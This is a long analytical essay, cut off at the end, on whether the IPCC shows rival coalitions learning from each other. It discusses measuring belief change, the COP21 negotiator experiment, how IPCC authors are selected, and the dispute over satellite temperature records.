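# The IPCC as a precedent for learning between rival coalitions in scientific risk assessment

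## What the IPCC does and what counts as learning between coalitions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a body of member governments that commissions scientists to assess climate research and approves the assessments they write. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the panel in 1988, and it has since completed six full assessments, which governments use as the scientific basis for the UN climate talks. Its authors read published research and judge how well the evidence supports each conclusion. The IPCC carries out no research of its own.

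### Why governments created it, and who does the work

The idea of a standing assessment body is older than the IPCC. *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* (Târziu, Gusheva and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Aksel Wiin-Nielsen, who became head of the WMO in 1980 and wanted an international board to keep research on carbon dioxide under review and interpret it for policymakers. Scientific conferences in the mid-1980s then issued strong joint statements on warming. According to *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Pearce and Mahony), many people doubted that such statements would be enough to move governments. A small advisory group had existed since 1986, but it had little money and was arguably too far from policymaking to have much effect. Departments of the US government also wanted officials to oversee knowledge with such large consequences. Complex negotiations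 between Washington and the WMO led to a panel of governments, which made political oversight part of the original design.

The founders asked the panel to assess the science, assess the impacts, and formulate strategies for responding. The third task soon caused trouble because several developing countries feared that the West, which dominated climate science, would use the panel to dictate climate policy. In 1990 governments moved the treaty negotiations to a separate committee, and the IPCC went back to assessment. *Q&A* (Keating, 2026), an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief, quotes the panel's current rulebook, which requires reports to be "neutral with respect to policy". The founders left the method of assessment almost entirely open, and the panel agreed its own rules of procedure only in March 1991, after its first report had come out.

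The IPCC's member governments make up the Panel. Their delegates meet about twice a year to settle budgets, outlines and timetables. They also elect the Bureau, a group of scientists who lead the work for one assessment cycle. The Bureau includes the IPCC's chair, currently Jim Skea, and the co-chairs of three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation, meaning ways to cut emissions. Each group produces a long report, and a synthesis report then combines the three.

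Authors are unpaid experts whom the Bureau selects to write part of an assessment. Reviewers are outside experts and government officials who comment on the drafts. Authors must address these comments but keep control of the chapters. Authors and delegates are separate groups with different jobs, so evidence about one group does not apply to the other.

### One report from outline to publication

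The Working Group I report of the seventh assessment, now in preparation, follows the usual sequence:

1. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and governments approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the Bureau makes the selection. For the seventh assessment it did so in August 2025.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts review it.
4. The authors revise the chapters and draft the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that governments will later approve. Experts and governments review both.
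5. The authors complete the chapters and revise the summary, and governments send a last round of written comments on the summary.
6. Delegates approve the summary with authors in the room, and governments accept the long report.
7. The IPCC publishes both.

The order is routine, but the dates for this cycle are in dispute. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists four timetables that governments considered in October 2026. The Working Group I report would be due in May 2028 under three of them and in April under the fourth. Governments disagree more about whether the other two reports should also be ready for the 2028 "global stocktake", the review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Some insist that they should, while others reply that developing countries need longer to review the drafts. Six in-person sessions in a row ended without agreement.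 On 4 December 2026 governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, said that work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

Step 6 contains two kinds of endorsement that people often confuse: approval of the summary and acceptance of the long report. The IPCC describes approval in a fact sheet as a line-by-line discussion that ends in agreement among the participating governments, in consultation with the authors. Governments accept the long report without discussing it line by line, signifying that its chapters give a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject. So delegates negotiate a few dozen pages, while the chapters, which can run to more than a thousand, stay in the authors' words. After approval,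 however, the authors may still alter the chapters where consistency with the summary requires it, and they must list those changes in writing.

### Three things people call learning

Other fields have tried to copy the IPCC. Governments set up a similar platform for biodiversity in 2012, and two health researchers, Mark Woolhouse and Jeremy Farrar, called in 2014 for one on antimicrobial resistance. People propose an "IPCC for AI" because experts dispute how dangerous advanced AI systems are, companies hold much of the evidence, and governments want a risk assessment that their rivals will also accept. Proponents see the IPCC as proof that such an assessment is possible, and some AI bodies already borrow parts of its design.

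Pearce and Mahony warn against assuming that the IPCC model transfers easily. One difficulty is that the IPCC's admirers credit it with "learning" but mean quite different things by the word.

Learning can mean that the IPCC has improved its own rules. Beck and Siebenhüner, in *Learning*, count at least three substantial revisions of IPCC procedure, in 1993, 1999 and 2010. The 1999 revision came after some US scientists accused one chapter's authors of getting round the review rules for the 1995 report. The 2010 revision followed the discovery of errors in the 2007 report, including a claim that Himalayan glaciers might disappear by 2035. Beck and Siebenhüner class nearly all of the changes as adaptive, meaning that they leave an organisation's aims and basic structure alone. An organisation can make such changes without any of its contributors changing their views about the climate.

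More often, people mean that governments have endorsed a text. Nearly every government, including those whose economies depend on oil, has endorsed the same reports. That is a real diplomatic achievement, but it is weak evidence about anyone's beliefs. The IPCC decides by consensus, which is agreement without a sustained objection, and a government can hold back an objection for many reasons. How governments later use a report is ambiguous too. Weible (2008), in *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems*, distinguishes learning, in which accumulated research slowly changes what decision makers believe, from political use, in which they cite research to justify a decision they have already made. A minister who quotes the IPCC to defend a carbon tax could be doing either. Plümer, in *When does policy learning lead to policy change?*, makes a related distinction between changes in beliefs,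 in policy preferences and in the policies governments produce.

In the remaining sense, which is the one at issue here, learning means that the participants changed their beliefs. Proposals for an AI body rely on this sense when they promise that rival camps will converge once they examine the evidence together. Every government could sign on to such a body, and it could update its rules every year, without the camps converging.

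### Coalitions and their beliefs

The advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s, is the most developed theory of how political rivals learn from each other. Sabatier and Christopher Weible restate it in a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process* (Sabatier 2007). They define a coalition as people from different organisations who share basic policy beliefs and coordinate to advance them. Coalitions can include officials, journalists and scientists as well as legislators and lobbyists. Most policy disputes involve two to five coalitions.

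In an imagined national dispute over a law to limit emissions, one coalition consists of environment officials, campaigners and many climate scientists. They think the state should restrain markets that do serious harm, and that warming is dangerous enough to justify binding limits on fossil fuels. The other, made up of energy companies, some economists and a group of legislators, would leave energy mostly to the market and considers warming too mild or too uncertain to justify limits. These are core beliefs, the values and policy positions that define each coalition and rarely change. Sabatier and Weible divide core beliefs into "deep core" beliefs about matters such as the proper role of government, which people mostly acquire in childhood, and "policy core" beliefs about one area of policy as a whole.

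Secondary beliefs are narrower, and in the same argument would include whether satellites and ground stations agree on the recent rate of warming, or what a carbon price would cost the country's steelmakers. Changing them takes less evidence and commits a person to less. Sabatier and Weible give the example of air pollution, where it is easier to change people's minds about its causes in Los Angeles than about its causes in the United States as a whole. It would be cross-coalition learning if an energy company's analyst accepted a corrected satellite record after reviewing the data with the other side's scientists, and still accepted it years later, even if the analyst went on opposing the law.

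Core beliefs resist evidence partly because people filter evidence through them, so members of opposed coalitions interpret the same finding differently. People also remember defeats better than victories, and come to overestimate their opponents' power and malice. Sabatier and Weible call this overestimation the "devil shift". It pushes people closer to their allies and makes them less willing to deal with the other side.

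The IPCC's best-known finding, that human activity is warming the planet, concerns the policy core, which includes beliefs about how serious a problem is overall and what causes it. On this theory, an assessment should be able to settle disputes over particular measurements long before it changes anyone's mind about that finding. The evidence only partly fits this prediction. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, cite a 2006 study by Larsen and colleagues that found learning across coalitions on secondary beliefs, as the theory predicts, and also on policy core beliefs, which was unexpected.

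### The professional forum hypothesis

Sabatier and his colleagues hypothesize that rival coalitions are most likely to learn from each other when there is a forum "prestigious enough to force professionals from different coalitions to participate" and "dominated by professional norms". They reason that prestige brings in experts who would otherwise stay among their allies, and that shared training and standards of evidence then make it harder for these experts to defend a bad argument just because it helps their side.

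Companion hypotheses predict that learning peaks at a middling level of conflict, because coalitions that barely clash ignore each other and coalitions in intense conflict only defend their positions. They also predict that learning is easier where good quantitative data exist and where the subject is a natural rather than a social system. If so, learning should be more likely in Working Group I than in Working Group III, where the arguments are over economies and policies. Weible and Nohrstedt report that tests of the forum hypothesis have given mixed results.

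The IPCC appears to offer considerable prestige, at least to its authors. For *Inside the IPCC*, O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck (2024) observed author meetings over the five years of the sixth assessment and conducted more than 200 interviews. They found that scientists generally regard selection as an honour, and one author told them that "my university president now knows who I am". But the hypothesis requires prestige to bring in rivals. O'Reilly and colleagues describe a selection process that deliberately mixes regions and disciplines, but a team mixed in both respects can still come entirely from one coalition. The prestige is also uneven. Pearce and Mahony attribute India's low participation partly to distrust of the IPCC as a possible vehicle for Western diplomacy.

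Authors also have strong professional norms and rely on habits they learned in peer review and research groups. O'Reilly and colleagues saw them borrow from diplomacy too, for instance by drafting sentences to sound neutral enough for governments to accept.

Sabatier and Weible later combined the forum hypothesis with research on mediation to derive nine conditions for a successful forum. The table compares the IPCC with these conditions. Its verdicts are inferences from how the IPCC works, because nobody has compared the conditions with measured changes in participants' beliefs.

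| Condition | The IPCC's position |
|---|---|
| Every side finds the status quo unacceptable | Doubtful: opponents of emission limits lose little from delay |
| All relevant groups take part | Partly met: selection balances regions and disciplines, not coalitions |
| A respected neutral takes the chair | Partly met: scientists lead, but governments elect them |
| Decisions need consensus | Met |
| Funding comes from more than one coalition | Partly met: governments with opposed positions contribute |
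| The same people meet repeatedly for a year or more | Met for authors, uncertain for delegates |
| Much of the dispute is empirical | Met for physical science, less so for mitigation |
| Participants come to trust each other | Plausible among authors; the documented case is between disciplines |
| Dissatisfied parties have few other venues | Not met |

The last row matters a good deal because a scientist who dislikes a chapter can publish elsewhere, and a government that dislikes a finding can fight it in the climate talks or withdraw. In January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*. The consensus row also deserves some suspicion. Sabatier and Weible wanted every party to have a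 veto because an excluded party can wreck an agreement later. That is a good reason to expect durable agreements, but it has little to do with whether anyone finds the other side's evidence convincing.

Delegates fit the hypothesis worst, because they speak for governments and act on instructions. Bomzan, who writes for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes how they handled the timetable in October 2026. A contact group produced seven options, cut them to four, and ran out of time. This was bargaining, which can happen a great deal in an expert forum. A delegate whom the authors have privately persuaded must still defend their ministry's position, while one who remains unpersuaded may give way on one sentence to win another. *The Effect of Organizational Affiliation On Learning As Policy Belief Change*, a conference paper on climate policy, lists organisational affiliation among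 the things that may constrain how people learn from new information. Sabatier and Weible even recommend that participants report back to their own side regularly, so that nobody agrees to something their group will later reject. These ties make agreements hold, but they also give delegates good reason not to change their minds.

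## Measuring whether an assessment has changed minds

People can endorse an assessment without believing it, so the published text cannot show whether anyone has changed their mind. Measuring a change requires asking the participants at least twice what they believe.

### What a claim of changed minds has to show

An economist at an energy company might join an assessment thinking there is a 30% chance that a carbon price would close her country's largest steelworks. After working on the assessment for three years, she might put the chance at 24%.

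The 30% is the baseline, and an interviewer has to record it before the work begins. An interviewer who meets her only at the end gets her memory of her earlier view, which may have drifted towards her current one. Later interviewers have to ask the question in the same words. At least one repeat should come well after the last meeting, because cross-coalition learning means a lasting change.

Even then, the assessment might not have caused the drop from 30% to 24%. In three years she will have read new studies and perhaps changed jobs. Researchers can check this with a comparison group of similar economists who did not take part. If they also went from 30% to 24%, she would probably have changed her mind without taking part. Likewise, contrarian scientists who gave up a claim in the dispute over satellite temperatures could have been responding to a correction that the whole field had read.

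Some researchers limit the influence of outside evidence by surveying people shortly before and after an event. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* surveyed players of a classroom-style climate negotiation between a few minutes and several days before and after each session. This method doesn't show whether the effect lasts. An assessment takes years, so it needs the comparison group to separate its effect from that of outside evidence.

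The people who join may also be more open to persuasion, or more committed to a cause, than those who stay away, and those who drop out halfway may be the ones who found the process least convincing. Choosing participants by lot would solve the self-selection problem but not the dropout problem. The IPCC does not do this, but governments nominate more experts than the Bureau selects, and the unsuccessful nominees would make a fair comparison group because they also wanted to join.

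Finally, the economist may not answer honestly. She may say 24% to please her new colleagues, or stay at 30% because her employer has publicly given that figure. Asking her in private reduces these pressures but doesn't remove them.

### How much weight people give to new evidence

Suppose the studies that the economist read put the chance of closure at 10%. A simple formula gives the weight, *w*, that she placed on them:

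*w* = (later belief − earlier belief) / (evidence − earlier belief)

For her, that is (24 − 30) / (10 − 30) = −6 / −20 = 0.3. She moved 30% of the way from her starting point to the studies' figure. Someone who ignored the studies would score 0, and someone who adopted their figure would score 1.

Psychologists use the same formula to calculate the "weight of advice". *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people, who typically estimated some quantity, received another person's estimate, and could then revise their own. On average, they moved 32% of the way towards the other estimate when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The economist therefore gave the studies about as much weight as these people gave to advice they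 had reason to think was poor.

The formula does not always give a usable weight. If the evidence matches the earlier belief, the denominator is zero and *w* is undefined. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of advice-taking by patients with schizophrenia, had to discard 2.33% of answers for this reason. If the evidence is merely close to the earlier belief, small fluctuations can produce large values of *w*. A person who starts at 11%, sees evidence at 10% and wavers up to 13% gets a *w* of −2, which is only noise. The later belief may also fall outside the interval between the earlier belief and the evidence. Had the economist gone from 30% to 36%, her *w* would be −0.3, and had she dropped to 5% it would be 1.25. Neither number is meaningful as a weight, though a move away from the evidence is worth reporting separately.

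Averages can mislead too. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) points out that a person who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% gives it an average weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. In an assessment, the same average could mean that everybody moved a little or that one coalition changed its mind completely while its rival did not move at all. Measuring learning between coalitions therefore requires the whole distribution, split by coalition.

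How much people change their beliefs also depends on where they start. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after people saw an AI system's recommendation. People with extreme beliefs made large changes when the recommendation contradicted them and almost none when it agreed. People with moderate beliefs made smaller changes than those with extreme beliefs who were contradicted. Two coalitions that start at different distances from the evidence could therefore give it different weights even if they are equally open-minded.

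A high *w* is not always the right response, either. It shows that an assessment had influence, but not that the influence was deserved. In *Updating climate beliefs based on latest IPCC report*, Freeman, Groom and colleagues looked at the IPCC's estimates of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet. The sixth assessment gave a narrower "likely" range than the fifth. A policymaker who took the new range at face value would be less willing to act, but one who combined it with earlier beliefs might become more willing.

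### The experiment at the Paris climate conference

Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) took measurements of this kind for *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts*. They interviewed 217 policymakers representing more than 100 countries at the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015. The letter describes more than half of them as active negotiators, although a table in its supplement lists 104, slightly under half. Eight led their delegations.

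Each policymaker assumed that countries would carry out their pledges to cut emissions and gave the probability that warming by 2100 would fall into each of four ranges: below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C. Only 18% gave probabilities that added up to 100%, so Bosetti and colleagues rescaled the rest. The respondents thought 2–3°C most likely. The conference where they were surveyed adopted the goal of staying "well below" 2°C, but their median probability for staying below 2°C was 8%.

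The interviewer then presented one possible path for emissions, roughly constant after 2030, and the warming that 30 climate models from the IPCC's fifth assessment projected for it. The policymakers saw the projections in one of three formats, assigned at random:

- a box covering the central 90% of the projections, with a line at the mean
- the same box, plus a dot for each model that fell outside it
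- the same box, plus a dot for every model

They then gave probabilities for the four ranges again, this time based on the projections.

About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change any of their four probabilities. The preprint by Bosetti and colleagues includes a measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, where zero means they are identical. On average, the policymakers' first answers were 0.41 from the forecast and their second answers 0.32, so they closed a little over a fifth of the gap. Their second answers were still closer to their first answers than to the forecast.

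The researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment in Rotterdam in May 2016 with European MBA students who were about to play delegates in a mock negotiation. The letter gives the number of students as 140 in its main text but 113 in its methods section. The students started with similar beliefs and moved further, and 25% adopted the forecast almost exactly.

Policymakers who saw every model plotted as a dot were more likely to move closer to the forecast, except for the range above 4°C. The advantage was not statistically significant on other measures, such as the overall distance from the forecast, and the format made no significant difference to the students. An assessment body could reasonably copy this format, since it takes almost no extra work, but should expect little benefit. The journal has since corrected *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts*,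 but only to fix authors' names in two references, which does not affect the results.

#### Why the policymakers moved so little

Bosetti and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that the policymakers may have been too sure of themselves. They rated their confidence in their first answers at a median of 5 out of 7, against 4 for the students. Laboratory work supports this explanation. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) made people more confident by giving them longer to look at a grid, and those people then gave less weight to new signals. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes advice discounting to confidence combined with low trust, and the Paris policymakers rated the credibility of the forecasts at a middling 4.6 out of 7. But confidence does not explain the responses of the negotiators, who matter most here. They stayed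 further from the forecast than the other policymakers did, yet they were no more confident, and confident negotiators stayed no further away than less confident ones.

Negotiators may also have hesitated to give answers that departed from their country's position, in which case the experiment partly measured what they felt able to say. Their first answers are some evidence against this, since they were much like everyone else's and frankly pessimistic about the 2°C goal.

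The third explanation appears in the preprint but not in the typeset journal version. The second question told respondents to take the emissions path as given, but some may instead have answered the easier question of how much warming they expected. A negotiator who expected countries to cut emissions faster after 2030 would then seem to be ignoring the climate models while actually doubting the emissions scenario.

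The first question left emissions after 2030 open and the second fixed them, so the "before" and "after" answers concern different things, even for respondents who followed the instructions perfectly. The formula for *w*, however, assumes that both answers are to the same question. Bosetti and colleagues also changed their view of what a good answer would be. In the preprint, they call adopting the forecast the rational choice for anyone without private information about the models. In the journal version, they accept that people who knew of controversies over the forecast could reasonably trust their own views more.

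#### What the Paris result can support

The experiment shows that a brief look at model results modestly changes most policymakers' views. It is much weaker evidence about the IPCC. The participants attended a UN climate conference and were not necessarily IPCC delegates. They studied a chart during one interview, whereas IPCC authors argue with colleagues for years. The experiment also had no later follow-up and no control group that answered twice without seeing the forecasts.

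The researchers also did not sort people into coalitions. The closest substitute is a comparison by country, in which policymakers from fossil-fuel exporters did not stay further from the forecast than others by a statistically significant margin. But only 34 respondents came from exporting countries, and country is a rough proxy for coalition.

Other experiments suggest that officials are not always this hard to persuade. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2019) found that Brazilian mayors and municipal officials were willing to pay to learn research results and changed their beliefs when they did. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023), which reports experiments with two development banks, found that policymakers changed their views more in response to good news than to bad, and gave little weight to how uncertain the results were.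 A risk assessment consists largely of bad news with wide uncertainty, so these findings are not encouraging for its effect on governments.

### What British MPs knew of an IPCC finding

Most politicians never take part in an assessment and learn of its findings second hand, if at all. Kenny and Geese (2025), in *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*, tested how well one finding had reached them. In September and October 2023, 100 UK MPs chose from six dates between 2025 and 2050 to answer when, according to a 2022 IPCC report, global emissions must peak by to limit warming to 1.5°C.

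Just under 15% picked 2025, the answer Kenny and Geese count as correct. About 31% said 2030, and 16% said 2050, perhaps because they confused the peak with Britain's target of net zero emissions by that year. With six options, random guessing would get about 17% right, so hardly any MPs may have known the finding. The British public did equally badly. About 27% of Labour MPs chose 2025, compared with 8.5% of Conservatives, but the sample is so small that this is a difference between roughly nine Labour MPs and four Conservatives.

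An MP who chose the "correct" answer, 2025, may have remembered the date but misunderstood the finding. McGrath (2022), in the BBC News story *Climate change*, reported that many people had misread it. The IPCC had written that emissions peak "at the latest before 2025", which readers took to mean that emissions could grow for three more years, but scientists involved in the report said that emissions had to fall immediately.

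Kenny and Geese surveyed MPs once, without a baseline, and asked what the report said. An MP could know the finding and reject it, or accept the need for urgent cuts without remembering the date. Their study therefore measures awareness and cannot show whether the IPCC changed anyone's beliefs. It does show that most legislators can be unaware of a finding that their government approved and newspapers put in headlines. The survey also left out ministers, who are not allowed to contradict government policy. Their answers would be an extreme case of strategic answering, and many IPCC delegates work under similar constraints.

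### The missing study of IPCC participants

No published study appears to have measured the beliefs of IPCC authors, reviewers or delegates both before and after they took part in an assessment, though existing research comes close in several ways.

For the *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors’ Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023), the working group sent 80 questions to 234 authors and review editors, and 152 replied. The questions covered the process and the finished report, and went out about six months after governments had approved the summary. Connors and colleagues note that people who had stopped contributing probably did not reply, so the survey probably missed those with most reason to be unhappy. Surveying people only afterwards was a lost opportunity, because about 63% of those selected were new to the IPCC, and a short questionnaire at the start would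 have recorded their views before the process could influence them.

Another survey asked authors about their beliefs, but only once. According to Coast Reporter's *New survey of IPCC authors reveals doubt and hope*, about 86% of the 211 past report authors who took part expected more than 2°C of warming by 2100. The academic paper on the survey, *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, reports strong correlations (0.55 to 0.78) between what authors believed and what they thought their peers believed. Authors with extreme views tended to think, wrongly, that they were close to the average. Participants are therefore poor judges of whether their group has converged, since each may assume that the others have come round to their own view.

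O'Reilly and colleagues observed author meetings and collected participants' own accounts, but they did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after. Fieldwork on national delegations has the same limit. Researchers could not observe author meetings until governments gave O'Reilly's team permission. A new body could avoid that delay by writing access for researchers into its founding rules.

### A protocol for an assessment body

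An assessment body could fill this gap with a short private questionnaire, given three times. The following design combines the methods above with fixes for their faults, but nobody has tested it on an assessment.

| When | What each person answers | What the answers provide |
|---|---|---|
| Before drafting | The probability of about ten outcomes, their confidence in each, and what they think peers and the rival coalition would say | A baseline that no draft has influenced |
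| After review, before governments see the final summary | The same questions in the same words, plus the evidence that mattered most | Change during the work |
| One year after publication | The same questions again, plus new evidence and any change of employer | Whether the change lasted |

The questions should cover both secondary and core beliefs. An AI risk assessment body might test a secondary belief by asking for the probability that a publicly available model will complete a specified cyberattack unaided by a given date, and a core belief by asking whether the risks justify binding limits on developers. Some questions should have outcomes that become known within the year, so that the body can check whether people's answers became more accurate as well as more alike. If a question depends on a scenario, the body has to state it in all three rounds to avoid the ambiguity in the Paris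 experiment.

*Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* presents a questionnaire for projects in which several teams analyse the same data. It recommends asking analysts how plausible they find a hypothesis before they see the data, so that the organisers can check whether prior beliefs predict what each team reports. An assessment body could do the same for its chapters in the first round. It should question people individually, though, rather than take one answer per team as that questionnaire does, because a joint answer would hide the disagreements it wants to study.

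An independent university team should hold the answers and publish only group results, so that no chair, employer or ministry can see what an individual said. Participants could also say how their organisation would answer. The gap between that answer and their own would show how far their role constrains them in public.

To measure *w* for authors, the research team should choose in advance particular studies or datasets that appear during the work and use those as the "evidence". A chapter's conclusion cannot serve this purpose for the people who wrote it, since they may have pulled the text towards their own views. Reviewers and delegates have less control over the chapters, so for them the chapters' conclusions are more reasonable to use.

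Nominees who were not selected should answer the same three questionnaires. Suppose that participants' average answer falls from 30% to 24%, while that of the unselected nominees falls from 30% to 27%. The assessment then accounts for three of the six points, if the two groups were otherwise alike. Drawing lots when several nominees are equally qualified for one place would make that assumption much safer.

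Small groups will limit what the body can learn. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, then with 200 people in each group the difference between the groups has a standard error of 1.5 points, and a three-point effect is just detectable. With 20 in each group the standard error is almost 5 points, and the same effect can't be distinguished from chance. If an assessment included only a handful of industry experts or dissenters, the body could not learn much about them from one cycle and would need to pool results over several.

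Some failures would show up early. If one coalition mostly declines to answer, the average of the remaining replies is worth little, so the body should publish response rates for each side. If private answers match official positions almost word for word, respondents probably do not trust the promise of confidentiality. If the two sides agree after the review but disagree again a year later, the body has recorded a temporary compromise rather than a change of mind.

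## Including scientists who reject the mainstream view

Scientists who never join an assessment cannot learn from its meetings, so the choice of authors limits learning between coalitions before drafting begins. The IPCC publishes figures on its authors' countries, gender and experience, but not on how many of them dispute mainstream conclusions.

### How the IPCC chooses its authors

On 15 September 2017 the IPCC asked governments, observer organisations and members of its Bureau to nominate authors for the sixth assessment within six weeks. The following April it announced that the working groups' bureaux had chosen 721 of 2,858 nominees, or about one in four. A later fact sheet (IPCC 2024) gives 743 from about 2,827 nominations, with the caveat that numbers shift slightly as authors join or resign. Competition grew for the seventh assessment, for which the Bureau chose 664 of 3,771 nominees,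 or fewer than one in five (IPCC 2025).

For Working Group I, the IPCC lists 31 coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters; 167 lead authors, who write them; and 36 review editors, who check that the authors consider reviewers' comments. Lead authors can ask contributing authors for help on narrow subjects.

The fact sheet says that author teams should reflect "a range of scientific, technical, and socio-economic views and backgrounds". There is no quota for this, and the bureaux can only choose from the names they receive. *Order of scientific assessment*, a scholarly chapter on IPCC procedure, points out that some qualified experts never hear of the call and others live in countries that nominate nobody. Governments can also filter by opinion. Donna Laframboise, a writer critical of the IPCC, told British MPs that Al Gore and Dick Cheney would have picked different scientists. That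 is plausible, but nobody has published the figures needed to test it. Dissenters may be rare among authors because governments don't nominate them, because the bureaux don't select them, or because few active climate researchers share their views.

### Author, reviewer or outsider

An assessment body can appoint a qualified dissenter as an author, invite their comments on drafts, or do neither. A lead author helps to write the text and argues with the same colleagues for several years. But one determined author can take up much of a small team's time, or win more space for a claim than its evidence deserves.

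The IPCC mostly relies on review. It encourages unsuccessful nominees to comment on the drafts, and the authors have to respond. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and IPCC author, defended this arrangement at a parliamentary hearing on the IPCC's 2013 report. According to the notes in Judith Curry's *UK Parliamentary Hearing on the IPCC*, which paraphrase the speakers, he said review brings in comments from directions the authors might not have considered. Laframboise replied that commenting on a text is very different from writing it. Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), added that the authors decide whether to heed the comments.

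Having review editors partly answers Lindzen's objection. Dessler (2026), in *The Fix is Still In*, compares them to journal editors, saying they go through all the comments and verify that the authors either changed the text or gave a valid scientific reason for not changing it. But a review editor can only insist on a reply, not make anyone agree with it. Review is also a poor setting for learning, because the two sides exchange written comments and may never meet.

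Leaving out scientists who reject the mainstream view is quicker, but they can still make their case through blogs, legislatures and sympathetic ministries. A body that excludes them may later face a rival report.

### Two dissenting authors in 2001

The IPCC's 2001 report had at least two lead authors who became prominent critics of its conclusions. John Christy, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, covered temperatures above the surface in the chapter about observed changes in climate. He and his colleague Roy Spencer had built a record of air temperatures from satellite data. Lindzen worked on the chapter about physical processes and feedbacks (effects of warming that strengthen or weaken it).

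The 2001 report accepted that the surface had very likely warmed faster than the air above it, as Christy's data indicated, and attributed the gap to different physical processes at different heights. Lindzen had less effect on the main message of his chapter. He had long argued that models exaggerate feedbacks, but the chapter still treated water vapour as a feedback that roughly doubles the warming.

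Their later accounts differ. Lindzen told the MPs that he had never felt political pressure as an author, and that any pressure was to avoid criticising models. According to Curry's notes, he thought the 2013 report contained nothing "overtly false" but that its summary left out too much.

Christy became more critical of the IPCC over time. In his testimony to a US House committee, *Examining the Process concerning Climate Change Assessments* (Christy, 2011), he recalled telling the National Academy of Sciences in 2001 that the work was "generally a pleasant experience", although he thought the report relied too much on the "hockey stick". This graph reconstructs a thousand years of Northern Hemisphere temperatures and shows a long, slight cooling followed by a steep rise. By 2011 he was accusing the IPCC of groupthink. He argued that lead authors formed close communities as they travelled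 to meetings together, and that they judged their own research alongside their critics'.

Christy's main example was the hockey stick graph, because the lead author for that section had made it himself. Christy says he repeatedly asked this author to include temperatures from a borehole in the Greenland ice, which indicated a warm period around the year 900, and that the section never mentioned them. He concedes he might have pressed harder. The chapter did discuss similar evidence from the Sargasso Sea, but concluded that such local warmth was weak evidence about the whole hemisphere.

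In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Christy (2015) asked Congress to direct 5–10% of the money for the IPCC and climate research to a "Red Team" of scientists, who would set out the alternatives they thought the IPCC had ignored. He described the IPCC's consensus as that "of those selected to agree with a particular consensus".

IPCC authors at the British hearing were answering other critics, but their replies are relevant to his charges. Peter Stott of the Met Office said that reconstructions of past temperatures played a fairly small part in the overall assessment. Allen said that the case for human influence rested on reproducible results and would stand without the IPCC. Brian Hoskins, a meteorologist at Imperial College London, partly agreed with the critics. He thought the IPCC tended to underestimate natural variability.

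The complaint that authors assess their own work is fair. In a small field, the person best qualified to judge a dataset may be the one who made it, and review editors reduce this problem without removing it. A body could bar authors from writing the passage that weighs their own results against a rival's. The charge that authors are selected for agreement is harder to support with Christy's own case. He takes his single term as a lead author as a sign of exclusion, but more than half of the sixth assessment's authors were new to the IPCC, so many earlier authors must have served only once.

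### How the satellite dispute was narrowed

The best example of learning by a dissenter comes from outside the IPCC. In the early 1990s, thermometers showed that the Earth's surface was warming, while satellites showed little or no warming in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Greenhouse gases should warm both, and the tropical troposphere most. Sceptics used the gap between the two records to question the climate models, and sometimes the surface warming itself.

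In 2000 the US National Research Council concluded that the surface warming was "undoubtedly real". Corrections to the satellite data had slightly narrowed the gap between the satellite and surface trends, but the council thought that most of the remaining gap was real too. The IPCC agreed a year later, but neither body had found the largest errors.

One of these errors came from the satellites' orbits. A satellite's orbit drifts over the years, which changes the time of day it passes over a given place. If it passes later and later in the afternoon, the usual cooling towards evening can look like a long-term cooling trend. Researchers correct for this, but a newly published article showed that the correction in the original satellite record was faulty. Once this was fixed, the record showed more warming. Other scientists found errors in weather balloon data, and another team produced its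 own satellite record of the lower troposphere.

The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Temperature Trends in the Lower Atmosphere* (2006) brought these results together. Christy was a lead author of its executive summary and led the chapter on observing systems. Spencer helped write the chapter on errors in the data, led by Carl Mears of Remote Sensing Systems, a company that produced a competing satellite record. Benjamin Santer, a frequent critic of Christy's conclusions, led the chapter that compared observations with models.

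They agreed that the significant global discrepancy "no longer exists". Every current dataset showed the troposphere warming, though most still showed slightly less warming there than at the surface since 1979. A discrepancy remained in the tropics, where almost all model runs showed the troposphere warming faster than the surface, while most observations showed it warming more slowly. The report favoured errors in the observations as the explanation but left the question open.

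#### What Christy conceded and what he did not

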